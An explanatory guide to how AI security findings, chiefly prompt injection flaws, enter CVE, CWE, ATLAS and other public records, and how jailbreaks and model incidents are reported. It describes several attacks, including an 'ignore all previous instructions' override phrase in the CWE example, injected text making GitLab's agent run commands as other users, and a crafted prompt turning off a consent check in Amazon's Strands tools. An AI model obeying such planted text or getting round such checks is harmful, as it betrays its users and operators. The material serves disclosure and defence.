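# How AI security work enters shared standards and public risk knowledge bases

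## What can be contributed, and to whom

AI security is the branch of computer security that covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. People who discover such attacks often describe them in a paper or blog post. A finding can also enter a shared record, which is a public list, catalogue or standard in which each item has a fixed name. The best known is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), CVE identifiers are meant to let several parties discuss a flaw and be confident they mean the same one.

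Other organisations accept other kinds of material. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to flaws. It also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods against AI systems, and D3FEND, a catalogue of countermeasures. OWASP, a software-security foundation that relies largely on volunteers, publishes ranked lists of risks and guides to dealing with them. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database collect reports specifically about AI systems. Committees at ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI write formal standards, and NIST, a US government agency, publishes frameworks and terminology. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed many of these sources and concluded that AI still lacks a widely accepted standard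 for categorising its weaknesses.

### Prompt injection and the GitLab flaw

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text in response to a prompt. A product's developer writes part of that prompt in advance as standing instructions. The product then adds the user's input and any web pages, files or messages relevant to the task, and the model receives all of it as text. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider supplies text that the model treats as an instruction.

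MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the public entry for the mistake that makes prompt injection possible, gives a harmless example. A small program asks the user for the identifiers of two CWE entries, inserts them into a prompt asking a chatbot to explain the difference, and prints the answer. An attacker follows the second identifier with a request to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate's poem about parrots. The chatbot explains the difference and then writes the poem. The fix is easy, because a valid identifier consists of the letters CWE, a hyphen and some digits, and the program can reject anything else.

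Most products can't rely on checking the form of their input. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands or call other programs, has to read free text, and no check on the form of that text will reliably separate a legitimate request from an attack. MITRE acknowledges in the entry that the model often can't tell them apart either. The harm depends on what the model is connected to. An attack that produces an offensive sentence in a chatbot can run the attacker's code if the model's output goes to a code interpreter.

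CVE-2026-96893 is a flaw of this type in the Enterprise Edition of GitLab, a platform for storing and building software. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions and potentially cause commands to run under other users' names, according to the record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of a public vulnerability database. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 19.4.2, 19.3.5 and 19.2.8. Help Net Security's *GitLab admins urged to patch critical RCE flaw (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026) reported that these versions were released on 12 October 2026.

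Eight kinds of contribution could come out of that one flaw, though the incident stays hypothetical for want of any known attack.

| Contribution | Content for the GitLab flaw | Body that takes it | Evidence it wants | Who decides | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: one exploitable flaw in one product | Affected versions, effect, fix | CVE Program, here through GitLab, which assigns numbers for its own products | A security impact in a named product and version | GitLab | Administrators, makers of scanning tools |
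| Weakness: a general type of mistake | Prompts built so that the model cannot separate outside text from the developer's instructions | CWE | A mistake that can recur across products, with real examples | MITRE's CWE team | Developers, people who classify CVE records |
| Technique: a way for an attacker to reach a goal | Planting text that an agent will take as an instruction | ATLAS | A demonstrated or observed attack, step by step | MITRE's ATLAS team | Defenders, testers who imitate attackers |
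| Incident: harm or near-harm that took place | None known | AI Incident Database | Reports that link an event to an AI system | The database's editors | Researchers, policymakers |
| Control: a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack | A barrier between one user's text and commands in another user's name | D3FEND, ATLAS, OWASP guides | Tests of the measure against the attack | Each project's maintainers | Developers, auditors |
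| Taxonomy: named and ordered categories | The place of prompt injection among other AI risks | AVID, OWASP, NIST | Cases that the present categories place badly | Project leads, or NIST staff | Authors of policies, people who compare tools |
| Benchmark: a repeatable test with a score | Crafted and harmless inputs, correctly labelled, with a scoring rule | Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models; MLCommons, an industry consortium | Sound labels and results that others can reproduce | The uploader on Hugging Face, a working group at MLCommons | Model developers, buyers |
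| Clause in a standard | A rule on how an agent must handle users' text | ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI | A need common to many products, and a way to check conformity | The body's members, by comment and vote | Suppliers, auditors, regulators |

### Telling the kinds apart

A vulnerability is a flaw in a specific product, and a weakness is the type of mistake behind it. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* reserves CWE identifiers for types of weakness and CVE identifiers for specific, publicly known flaws in specific products.

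One weakness can therefore underlie many vulnerabilities. GCVE listed 19 CVE records under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026. A month later, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29. At least two of these are in GitLab. OSV's *CVE-2026-15077* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the platform's AI-assisted code review that could have let a user see information from projects they weren't allowed to access.

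These counts show how often people chose the label and are a poor guide to how common the mistake is. MITRE cautions that a different entry may fit if the attack is a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its own restrictions, or if the root cause is trust in a third-party source. The latter can happen in indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives in a source such as a web page. Organizations apply the label differently. The security firm VulnCheck used only CWE-1427 for a flaw in MoviePilot, a media tool whose agent could pick up hostile instructions from web pages and torrent data. VulDB, another database, gave a flaw in the program DeepSeek-Reasonix a second label, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

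A technique describes the same events from the attacker's side. MITRE uses the related term "attack pattern" for the common approach to exploiting a weakness. Planting text where an agent will read it worked against both GitLab and MoviePilot, and GitLab's patch doesn't protect other products from the method. This is the main reason to write up a technique separately from the flaw through which it was first found.

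Something must have happened for a case to count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, as Krawczyk and colleagues describe it, counts alleged harms and near-harms as incidents and files potential harms separately as "issues". The harm taxonomy of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires four things: someone who was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. GitLab's flaw meets only the requirement for an AI system.

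Public knowledge bases list surprisingly few controls. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the D3FEND page on this weakness, lists no related defensive technique, though MITRE marks the page as experimental. The CWE entry does offer mitigations and rates cleaning user input as highly effective, but this is hard to reconcile with its statement that models often cannot recognise a malicious instruction. In a second example in the entry, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first adds an instruction to refuse such requests, then suggests keeping the secret out of the instructions, which is a stronger control because it works whether or not the model obeys.

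Taxonomies and benchmarks start from many findings at once. MITRE lists CWE-1427 both with other weaknesses of AI products and under command injection, a much older family of mistakes. Both placements are defensible because an AI specialist will look in the AI group and a web developer in the injection family. AVID instead sorts risks by domain (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development at which they arise. Anyone who proposes a new category has to show that people cannot already find the issue under an existing one.

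Labelling matters more than size in a benchmark. Krawczyk and colleagues report how HiddenLayer, an AI security company, rated public collections of prompt injections. HiddenLayer advised against HackAPrompt, which has 602,000 samples but no labels and a narrow range of attacks. It recommended a collection of 5,000 samples from the firm Qualifire, of which 60% are harmless. A benchmark needs harmless samples because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

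### Formal standards and open projects

The bodies in the table divide roughly into formal standards bodies and open projects. ISO and IEC publish joint international standards on information technology, and their members are national bodies, one for each country. An expert usually takes part through a national body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, which casts the vote. An outside organisation can obtain a liaison, an official link that lets it submit text and comments but not vote. CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way within Europe. ETSI admits companies, universities and public agencies directly, although national bodies still vote on the documents it issues as European Standards. Drafts pass through fixed stages of comment and ballot, and the publisher owns the finished text. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC generally charge for their standards, while ETSI's are free.

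An open project has no national votes, its drafts are public, and anyone may contribute, but the maintainers decide what to include. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted what became CWE-1427, a working group commented on it, and MITRE's staff have edited it since. MITRE keeps the copyright in CWE but lets anyone use the list for free. OWASP publishes its material under licences that permit copying and adaptation.

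CVE is open in a more limited sense. Anyone can report a flaw, but only an organisation authorised as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign it an identifier, and only within that organisation's stated scope. Only the programme's participants, including its working groups, can propose changes to the rules, and the CVE Board must approve them. NIST invites public comment on its drafts, but its own staff decide the final text, which is free to read.

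Contributors mostly choose between speed and contractual or legal force. An open project can correct an entry in its next release. A formal standard changes slowly, but buyers write it into contracts, and the European Commission can cite a European standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to conform to the corresponding law.

### Guidance and requirements

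Guidance gives advice, while a requirement sets a condition that a product or organisation either meets or fails. The difference is often a single verb, as in ISO standards, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The CVE Program's rules make the same distinction in capitals: a CNA MUST NOT classify general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, SHOULD agree when a supplier finds a vulnerability in a product, and MAY decide that a well-documented, widely known default setting is not a vulnerability.

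Much of the published material on AI security is guidance. Krawczyk and colleagues describe Google's Secure AI Framework as mainly a playbook of best practices. To become a requirement, advice must be rewritten so that an auditor can test it. "Developers should treat users' text as untrusted" is reasonable advice, but an auditor cannot test it. A requirement drawn from the GitLab flaw might read, "The agent shall not run a command in one user's name on the basis of another user's text." It would need a test that sets the number of attempts and the number of failures allowed, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. MITRE also advises developers to repeat each test case several times.

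A requirement in a voluntary standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a company's own claim of conformity brings it into force.

### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in another party's product tells the supplier first, and the two agree on a date for publication. They keep the flaw secret until then, under an embargo, while the supplier prepares a fix. The embargo is meant to keep attackers from learning how to exploit the flaw before users can protect themselves. It has a deadline because a supplier under no pressure may leave the flaw open, and others may find it in the meantime.

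The CVE Program lists embargoes and agreed dates among the common elements of disclosure policies but prescribes no policy itself; each CNA has to publish its own. GitLab's release of 12 October fixed CVE-2026-96893. One of GitLab's own employees had found the flaw, so the company had no outsider to coordinate with. According to Help Net Security, the same release fixed CVE-2026-97229, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 that a researcher using the name joaxcar had reported through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports.

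Disclosure matters for the other kinds of contribution too. Open projects often discuss proposals in public, so using an unrepaired flaw as an example when proposing a new weakness or technique may disclose the flaw.

### What to settle before submitting

A flaw in one product is a candidate for a CVE record, while a mistake that independent developers keep making is a candidate for CWE. To decide whether several problems are one vulnerability or more, the CVE Program asks CNAs to consider whether a supplier could fix each independently. If one error arises only when another does, they should normally count as a single vulnerability.

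A flaw can have a CVE number even if no fix exists. The MoviePilot record, for example, lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and names no repaired version. It helps to show that the flaw is fixable by pointing to something in the product that a repair would change, but this is difficult when the problem lies in the model's behaviour. The CVE rules advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. Many ways around an AI product's safety filter would probably fall under that advice and need to be reported through another channel.

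A flaw that is not yet public goes to the supplier first. A public flaw may still lack a shared record, because publication does not create one. For example, a prompt injection flaw in Context7, which supplies software documentation to AI coding agents, became public on 5 March 2026 but had no CVE record until 18 August.

Finally, evidence of a real attack makes an incident report or an ATLAS case study possible. Without it, a contributor has to rely on a demonstration. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a note on exploitation to many CVE records. For a flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, the note is "poc", meaning that a proof of concept is public. For the GitLab flaw, the note was "none" on 14 October 2026.

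## Getting a CVE record for a flaw in an AI product

A CVE record begins with a report to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). There were more than 530 CNAs by the summer of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, reserves an identifier for it and later publishes the record. For ordinary software, the main difficulty is finding the right CNA and giving it enough evidence. With an AI product, the CNA may also refuse an identifier because it regards the reported behaviour as a property of the model.

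### Finding the CNA and making the report

The CVE Program's List of Partners gives each CNA's scope, a public contact and a link to its disclosure policy. Under the program's rules, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, must get the first opportunity to assign an identifier (the "right of first refusal"). A flaw in GitLab's AI agent therefore goes to GitLab. VulnCheck assigned the identifier for the flaw in MoviePilot, which comes from a developer who uses the name jxxghp on GitHub. VulnCheck does this for many products it doesn't make. GCVE counted 6,106 VulnCheck records over 180 days, compared with 312 from GitLab.

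An AI agent often relies on packages from several suppliers, and a flaw may be in any of them. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE ID. If a supplier traces a flaw to someone else's component, it must let the component's supplier decide first whether to assign the ID, if that supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

The report should be short. In July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities. The forum notes record complaints about long, polished reports that turned out to be wrong (CVE Program, 2026). Stig Palmquist, one of the speakers, recommended giving only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the flaw, with a proof of concept, a test or a proposed patch as evidence. For a prompt injection, it also helps to give the model's version, the exact text and the number of attempts that succeeded. Otherwise the supplier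 may try the text once, see nothing happen and close the report.

CNAs have been advised, but not required, to give independently fixable flaws separate identifiers, and some have bundled several flaws into one record. In September, the CVE Board planned a one-week vote on making separate identifiers mandatory, according to its minutes (2026). Someone who finds three independent flaws in an agent should probably describe them separately from the start.

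### Reservation, embargo and publication

A CNA that accepts a report reserves an identifier and must give it to the reporter. No details are public under that number yet, but both sides can use it in their drafts. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) is to reserve the number early in many cases, once it has confirmed the problem and begun work on a fix. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It asks the reporter to keep the details private until there is a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and only then works out a disclosure timeline with them. The policy sets no deadline for the fix, so a reporter who wants one should propose a date early.

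A CVE record can't be the first public disclosure of a flaw. It must link to at least one public page about the flaw, which should be readable without a login. The page can be a supplier's advisory or a researcher's write-up, such as a blog post. The MoviePilot record links to a write-up by the security firm Lasso. Once a CNA has made an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

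The time from reservation to publication was about 30 hours for a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, 19 days for the GitLab flaw and 54 days for MoviePilot. These figures exclude any wait before the CNA reserved a number. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a CNA, said in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that some flaws get an identifier "almost immediately" and others take weeks or months, depending on who handles them. CNAs also have more to process. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports over 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September.

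### When the supplier refuses or doesn't answer

If the flaw is already public, the CNA with the best claim has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier as quickly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after it learns of the refusal. The 2024 revision of the rules introduced the time limit, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024).

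No such deadline applies to a flaw that is still secret. The rules require a CNA to answer requests "in a timely manner" but don't define the phrase, and a reporter who disagrees with a refusal has to go through the CVE Program's dispute procedure. Publishing the flaw is therefore the quickest way to force a decision, but it also exposes the flaw to attackers, so a reporter should at least give the supplier a reasonable embargo period first.

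If the supplier isn't a CNA, the reporter can approach a research CNA such as VulnCheck. If that fails, the reporter can go to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, which takes cases that no other CNA covers. A CNA of last resort may skip notifying the supplier to save effort, so the reporter shouldn't assume that anyone else has done it.

At the July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort have to make decisions with incomplete technical information, while overloaded suppliers struggle to check the findings in time. AI tools are also finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier.

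If a supplier objects after publication, the CNA may mark the record as disputed, and must add an explanation. The identifier remains usable, which matters for AI flaws because suppliers and researchers often disagree about whether a behaviour is a defect.

### Reading the GitLab record

CVE-2026-96893, the prompt injection flaw in GitLab's AI agent, has a fairly complete record. These are its main fields.

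| Field | Entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 23 September 2026 | GitLab set the number aside |
| Published | 13 October 2026, 01:05 UTC | The record became public, just after the patches of 12 October |
| Assigner | GitLab | The supplier acted as its own CNA |
| Affected versions | 19.1 up to 19.2.8, 19.3 up to 19.3.5, 19.4 up to 19.4.2 | The last number in each range is the first repaired version |
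| Weakness type | CWE-1427 | The type of mistake behind prompt injection |
| Severity | 7.3 out of 10, "high" | GitLab's own rating under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) |
| Credit | Mert Coskuner | A GitLab employee found the flaw |
| References | A GitLab work item and the patch release notes | The public pages that the CVE Program requires |
| CISA's addition, 14 October | Exploitation: none. Automatable: no. Technical impact: total | Data to help users decide how urgently to act |

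The 19.1 series had no fixed version, so its users had to upgrade to 19.2.8 or later. The record marks versions outside the three ranges as unaffected. GitLab's description limits the flaw to the Enterprise Edition, but the machine-readable product name doesn't specify the edition. A scanner that relies on that name alone could wrongly flag the free Community Edition.

In its CVSS severity score, GitLab rated the attack as possible over a network and low in complexity. The attacker needs an ordinary account and some action by another user. The possible damage to confidentiality and integrity is high, with none to availability. CVSS has no component for how often the planted text works on a language model, so an injection that works occasionally could get the same score as one that works every time.

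CISA added its data in a separate part of the record about 27 hours after publication, without changing GitLab's entries. The data uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). "None" means CISA knew of no attacks and no public proof of concept. "Automatable: no" means an attacker can't reliably run the whole attack by script against many targets, which fits GitLab's view that the attack requires another user to act. "Total" is the higher of two levels of technical impact and applies to flaws that give an attacker full control of the software or full access to its information.

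An administrator can use this information to patch GitLab, but a developer of another agent would learn little from it. GitLab mentions "certain conditions" without naming them and doesn't say where the attacker would place the text.

### Which AI flaws qualify

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Since 2024, the rules have barred a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) from using the type of technology, such as AI or cloud, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier.

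A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building agents, is the kind that easily qualifies for a CVE record. One of the package's tools runs Python code after asking a person for consent. A crafted prompt could send the request through another tool that batches calls, and include a setting that turned off the consent check. An attacker might then run code on the machine hosting the agent. Although the attack involves a language model, the consent check failed in ordinary code, and Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5.

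Offensive text that a user coaxes from a chatbot does not warrant a CVE record by itself, because CNAs should not treat behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker extra access.

People in the CVE Program have found it hard to agree on the cases in between. By January 2025 its AI Working Group was drafting a position on AI flaws for the CVE Board (2025). The CVE Program (2025) reported that month that the group had surveyed its members on specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results". The group also had to settle basic questions of terminology, such as how a model differs from a system. It published a blog post on 18 February 2025 and asked for comments, especially from CNAs and other groups in the field (CVE Program, 2025).

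By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products that contain AI. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook mainly covers prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which opening a model file can run code that an attacker has hidden there. The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. It also discussed the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

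The general rules leave much to the CNA's judgement but favour acceptance. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier so that people can refer to the problem. If a consensus later forms about a type of "vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE Program must consider changing its guidance.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's November 2025 policy is narrower. It excludes what it calls AI model safety vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to separate reporting channels. OpenAI will generally assign CVE identifiers to exploitable and important flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws in the systems it runs itself.

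Whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier can therefore depend more on where the code runs than on the type of attack. A prompt injection that steals a user's files would be a good candidate for an identifier in a coding tool that people install on their own computers, but it would probably not get one in a service that runs on OpenAI's servers, even if the damage were the same.

The CVE Program accepts records for hosted services and has a tag for products that exist only in that form. There is a case for not issuing a record when OpenAI repairs its own servers, because the main use of a CVE record is to tell people what to update, and customers have nothing to install. But a customer may also want to know whether somebody could have read their data before the repair, and that is harder to look up or ask about without an identifier.

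A CNA that documents in advance that it won't assign a CVE ID counts as having refused under the 72-hour procedure, so someone who has published a server-side flaw in an OpenAI product could ask the responsible Root to decide, despite OpenAI's policy. This is less promising for jailbreaks, because the Root would still have to find a security impact.

The policy is also limited to flaws discovered outside OpenAI's normal internal security work. GitLab published a record for a flaw that one of its employees had found, but OpenAI's policy does not require OpenAI to do the same.

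### Whether a model itself can have a CVE

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA, gives the fullest argument against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

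It reaches this view by going through the known attacks. Someone who copies a model by sending it many queries is exploiting a service that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. A model that reveals parts of its training data is doing normal inference, in NVIDIA's view, and the operator should add protections such as query monitoring. Jailbreaks and manipulated images also work on a model that is applying its parameters as trained, so the application has to detect or contain them. When a model file runs malicious code as it loads, the fault is in the file format or the loading software, and that software should get the CVE.

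NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has poisoned during training, such as an image classifier that gives the wrong label whenever a hidden trigger appears. The poisoned weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are a distinct file that users can identify and remove. Even here, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from would often work better.

There is a strong argument for giving prompt injection flaws in different products separate CVE records. The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. For language models, a single identifier would cover practically every product that contains a model, and nobody could use it to decide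 what to patch. GitLab and Amazon each had something specific to fix in their own products, so separate records make sense. The weakness type CWE-1427 already describes what such flaws have in common.

NVIDIA's comparison with databases is less convincing. NVIDIA points out that in an SQL injection attack, the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that passes on unchecked queries. But developers can prevent SQL injection by using database features that keep commands separate from data. Language models offer no equally reliable separation. The application can limit the damage by restricting what an agent is allowed to do, but this often has significant drawbacks.

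The main objection is that people who build on a model would have no identifier to track. Suppose one release of a downloadable model leaks private training data when given a certain prompt, and the next release doesn't. Hundreds of companies may still be using the older one. Under NVIDIA's approach, each company is responsible for protecting its own application, but scanners have no record to match, and the companies may never hear of the problem. Assigning a separate CVE to each application would be clumsy, and most of the applications would probably never get one.

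NVIDIA's exception for poisoned models strengthens this objection. Poisoned weights might deserve an identifier because the flaw is reproducible and belongs to a particular file. But an accidental flaw can also be reproducible and belong to a particular file, and it makes no difference to the user whether somebody intended it. NVIDIA's emphasis on remediation is also stricter than the CVE Program's rules, which don't require a fix before an identifier is assigned.

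The exception should therefore cover any reproducible security flaw that is specific to one released set of weights. That would still leave out most jailbreaks, which work in some form on nearly every model. It would also be of little use for hosted models that suppliers change without a new version number, since a record has to refer to something that stays the same.

### AI flaws in the list so far

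*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examines about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to measure how many involve AI. Maugeri used an actor-critic system of AI agents, in which one part proposes a classification and another checks it, to sort the records into three groups: no connection with AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. The system then matched the adversarial group to NIST's taxonomy of such attacks.

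About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, involved AI. Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial attacks made up 0.52%, or around 670. Disclosures of adversarial attacks increased starting in 2024. Some categories in NIST's taxonomy had few examples, and Maugeri called for more research on them and for more detailed reports.

The proportions fit the working group's view that most problems are in the software around the model, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the list contains only flaws that CNAs accepted. If CNAs turn away flaws in models, those flaws will be rare in the list however common they are in practice.

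The 0.52% is best treated as a rough estimate because classification errors could also affect it. A system that wrongly put one in every 200 unrelated records into the adversarial group would create about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group contains.

### AI companies as CNAs

AI companies have recently become important to the CVE Program as finders of flaws as well as suppliers. Their models can now find many vulnerabilities in other people's software, and the usual procedures were not designed for that volume. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, then CISA's chief of vulnerability response, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the program.

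In response, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies act as research CNAs, with requirements beyond the normal rules. A human must validate each finding, and the company must provide reproducible evidence, a weakness type and the affected versions. The company should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said such proposals are unwelcome. It should not assign an identifier to a flaw that could arise only in an unsupported installation or in one with no real security relevance.

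Before assigning anything, the company has to make three checks on scope:

- If the supplier is a CNA, or the List of Partners names it under another CNA, the AI company may not assign.
- If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms and conditions make this impossible.
- When it contacts the supplier, it must say that the supplier can choose any CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA itself, the AI company may assign and publish after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so.

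Seventy-two hours is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a package in the evenings. The same terms also require the company to notify maintainers before disclosure and to minimise the time that users are exposed without a fix. The 72 hours are therefore best read as the wait before the company may take over the paperwork, with the publication date still decided through coordinated disclosure. The terms could state this more clearly.

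The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review of its results, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE records. The CVE Program may then continue, change, expand, extend or end it. The published terms give no start date. On 19 August 2026, the CVE Board (2026) discussed how the community saw the pilot. If the pilot had started by then, the review is due by February 2027.

The terms and the August minutes don't name any participants or report any results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an obvious candidate, but its status as a CNA doesn't show that it is in the pilot. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the CVE Program made Anthropic a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope covering software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This is a supplier's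 normal role, and OpenAI has the same one.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find. On 2 November 2026, it showed 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 629 patched and 733 identifiers assigned, or about one identifier for every seven findings reported. The 733 include GHSA numbers, which GitHub gives to its own security advisories, so the number of CVEs is unknown. The identifiers also can't be counted as results of the pilot, because any authority may have assigned them.

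The same figures suggest why the CVE Program insists on human validation. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate is somewhat generous because it includes duplicates and findings that maintainers chose not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Anthropic reported another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives.

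Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy governs reports to the company, including reports of flaws in Claude itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software.

In August the Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within existing CNA rules and scopes. It also decided to convene a small group to review scope, duplicate findings and credit, and to recommend any changes needed. Duplicates are likely to be the most common problem for reporters. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the July forum that organisations may find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of it months later. Reporters can check for duplicates before requesting an identifier by searching the CVE list and asking the supplier whether it already has one for the flaw.

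## Reporting model flaws and incidents that get no CVE

Jailbreaks, leaks of training data and harmful incidents usually get no CVE record. People who find one can still report it to the developer, a public database or a government agency.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting forms and schemes between July 2025 and January 2026. The table covers 11 of them and is based mainly on that comparison.

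| Route | What it takes | Required fields | Who checks | What becomes public | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's content form | Outputs that break OpenAI's policies | 6–9 | OpenAI | No route to publication | January 2026 |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Security flaws in OpenAI's products | 4 | Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, and OpenAI | Publication possible | September 2025 |
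| Anthropic's disclosure form | Security flaws in Anthropic's models and services | 5 | HackerOne, a bounty platform, and Anthropic | Publication possible | July 2025 |
| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws in Google's AI products | 8–9 | Google | Publication possible | January 2026 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty | Flaws in any AI system | 9 | 0DIN | Publication possible | August 2025 |
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | CERT/CC | Vulnerability notes | July 2025 |
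| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures of general-purpose AI | 6 | AVID's curators | The report | February 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Harms, near-harms and potential harms | 7 | The database's editors | The incident's page | March 2026 |
| OECD reporting framework | Incidents and hazards | 7 | Governments that adopt it | No open form yet | July 2025 |
| MITRE's AI incident form | Incidents in any AI system, mainly attacks | 15 | MITRE | No route to publication | July 2025 |
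| CISA's incident form | Security incidents | 18–20 | CISA | No route to publication | July 2025 |

Only Anthropic's form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allow anonymous reports.

### Starting with the developer

Only the developer can change a hosted model, so reports of flaws should normally go to the developer first. Choosing the channel can be awkward. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty and accepts them through another channel. Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty covers only three, and content violations go to a different channel. Anthropic's model safety bounty is by invitation only. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

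Developers said that a report needs more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface (API) or other companies' products. A useful report includes the version, the mode, how the reporter accessed the model, and the reporter's country, which can affect the developer's legal duties. A session identifier helps the developer find the conversation in its logs.

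It helps if a jailbreak report shows an effect on someone other than the user. Google says it rejects jailbreak reports partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and partly because a complete fix may be impossible. A report of a training-data leak should say whose data leaked and why the reporter had no right to see it, because vendors' policies cover security breaches much more consistently than unwanted outputs.

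Some evidence is illegal to hold, so if a model produces child sexual abuse material, even attaching the output to a report may be an offence. Of the 12 schemes, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form. These cases should go to specialist bodies such as NCMEC, the American clearing house for missing and exploited children.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model might have the same flaw. Anyone who wants other companies to know about a flaw has to tell them separately.

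### Disclosure policies at 264 vendors

Many companies have no channel for reporting flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories. They searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts, and then checked each company's site.

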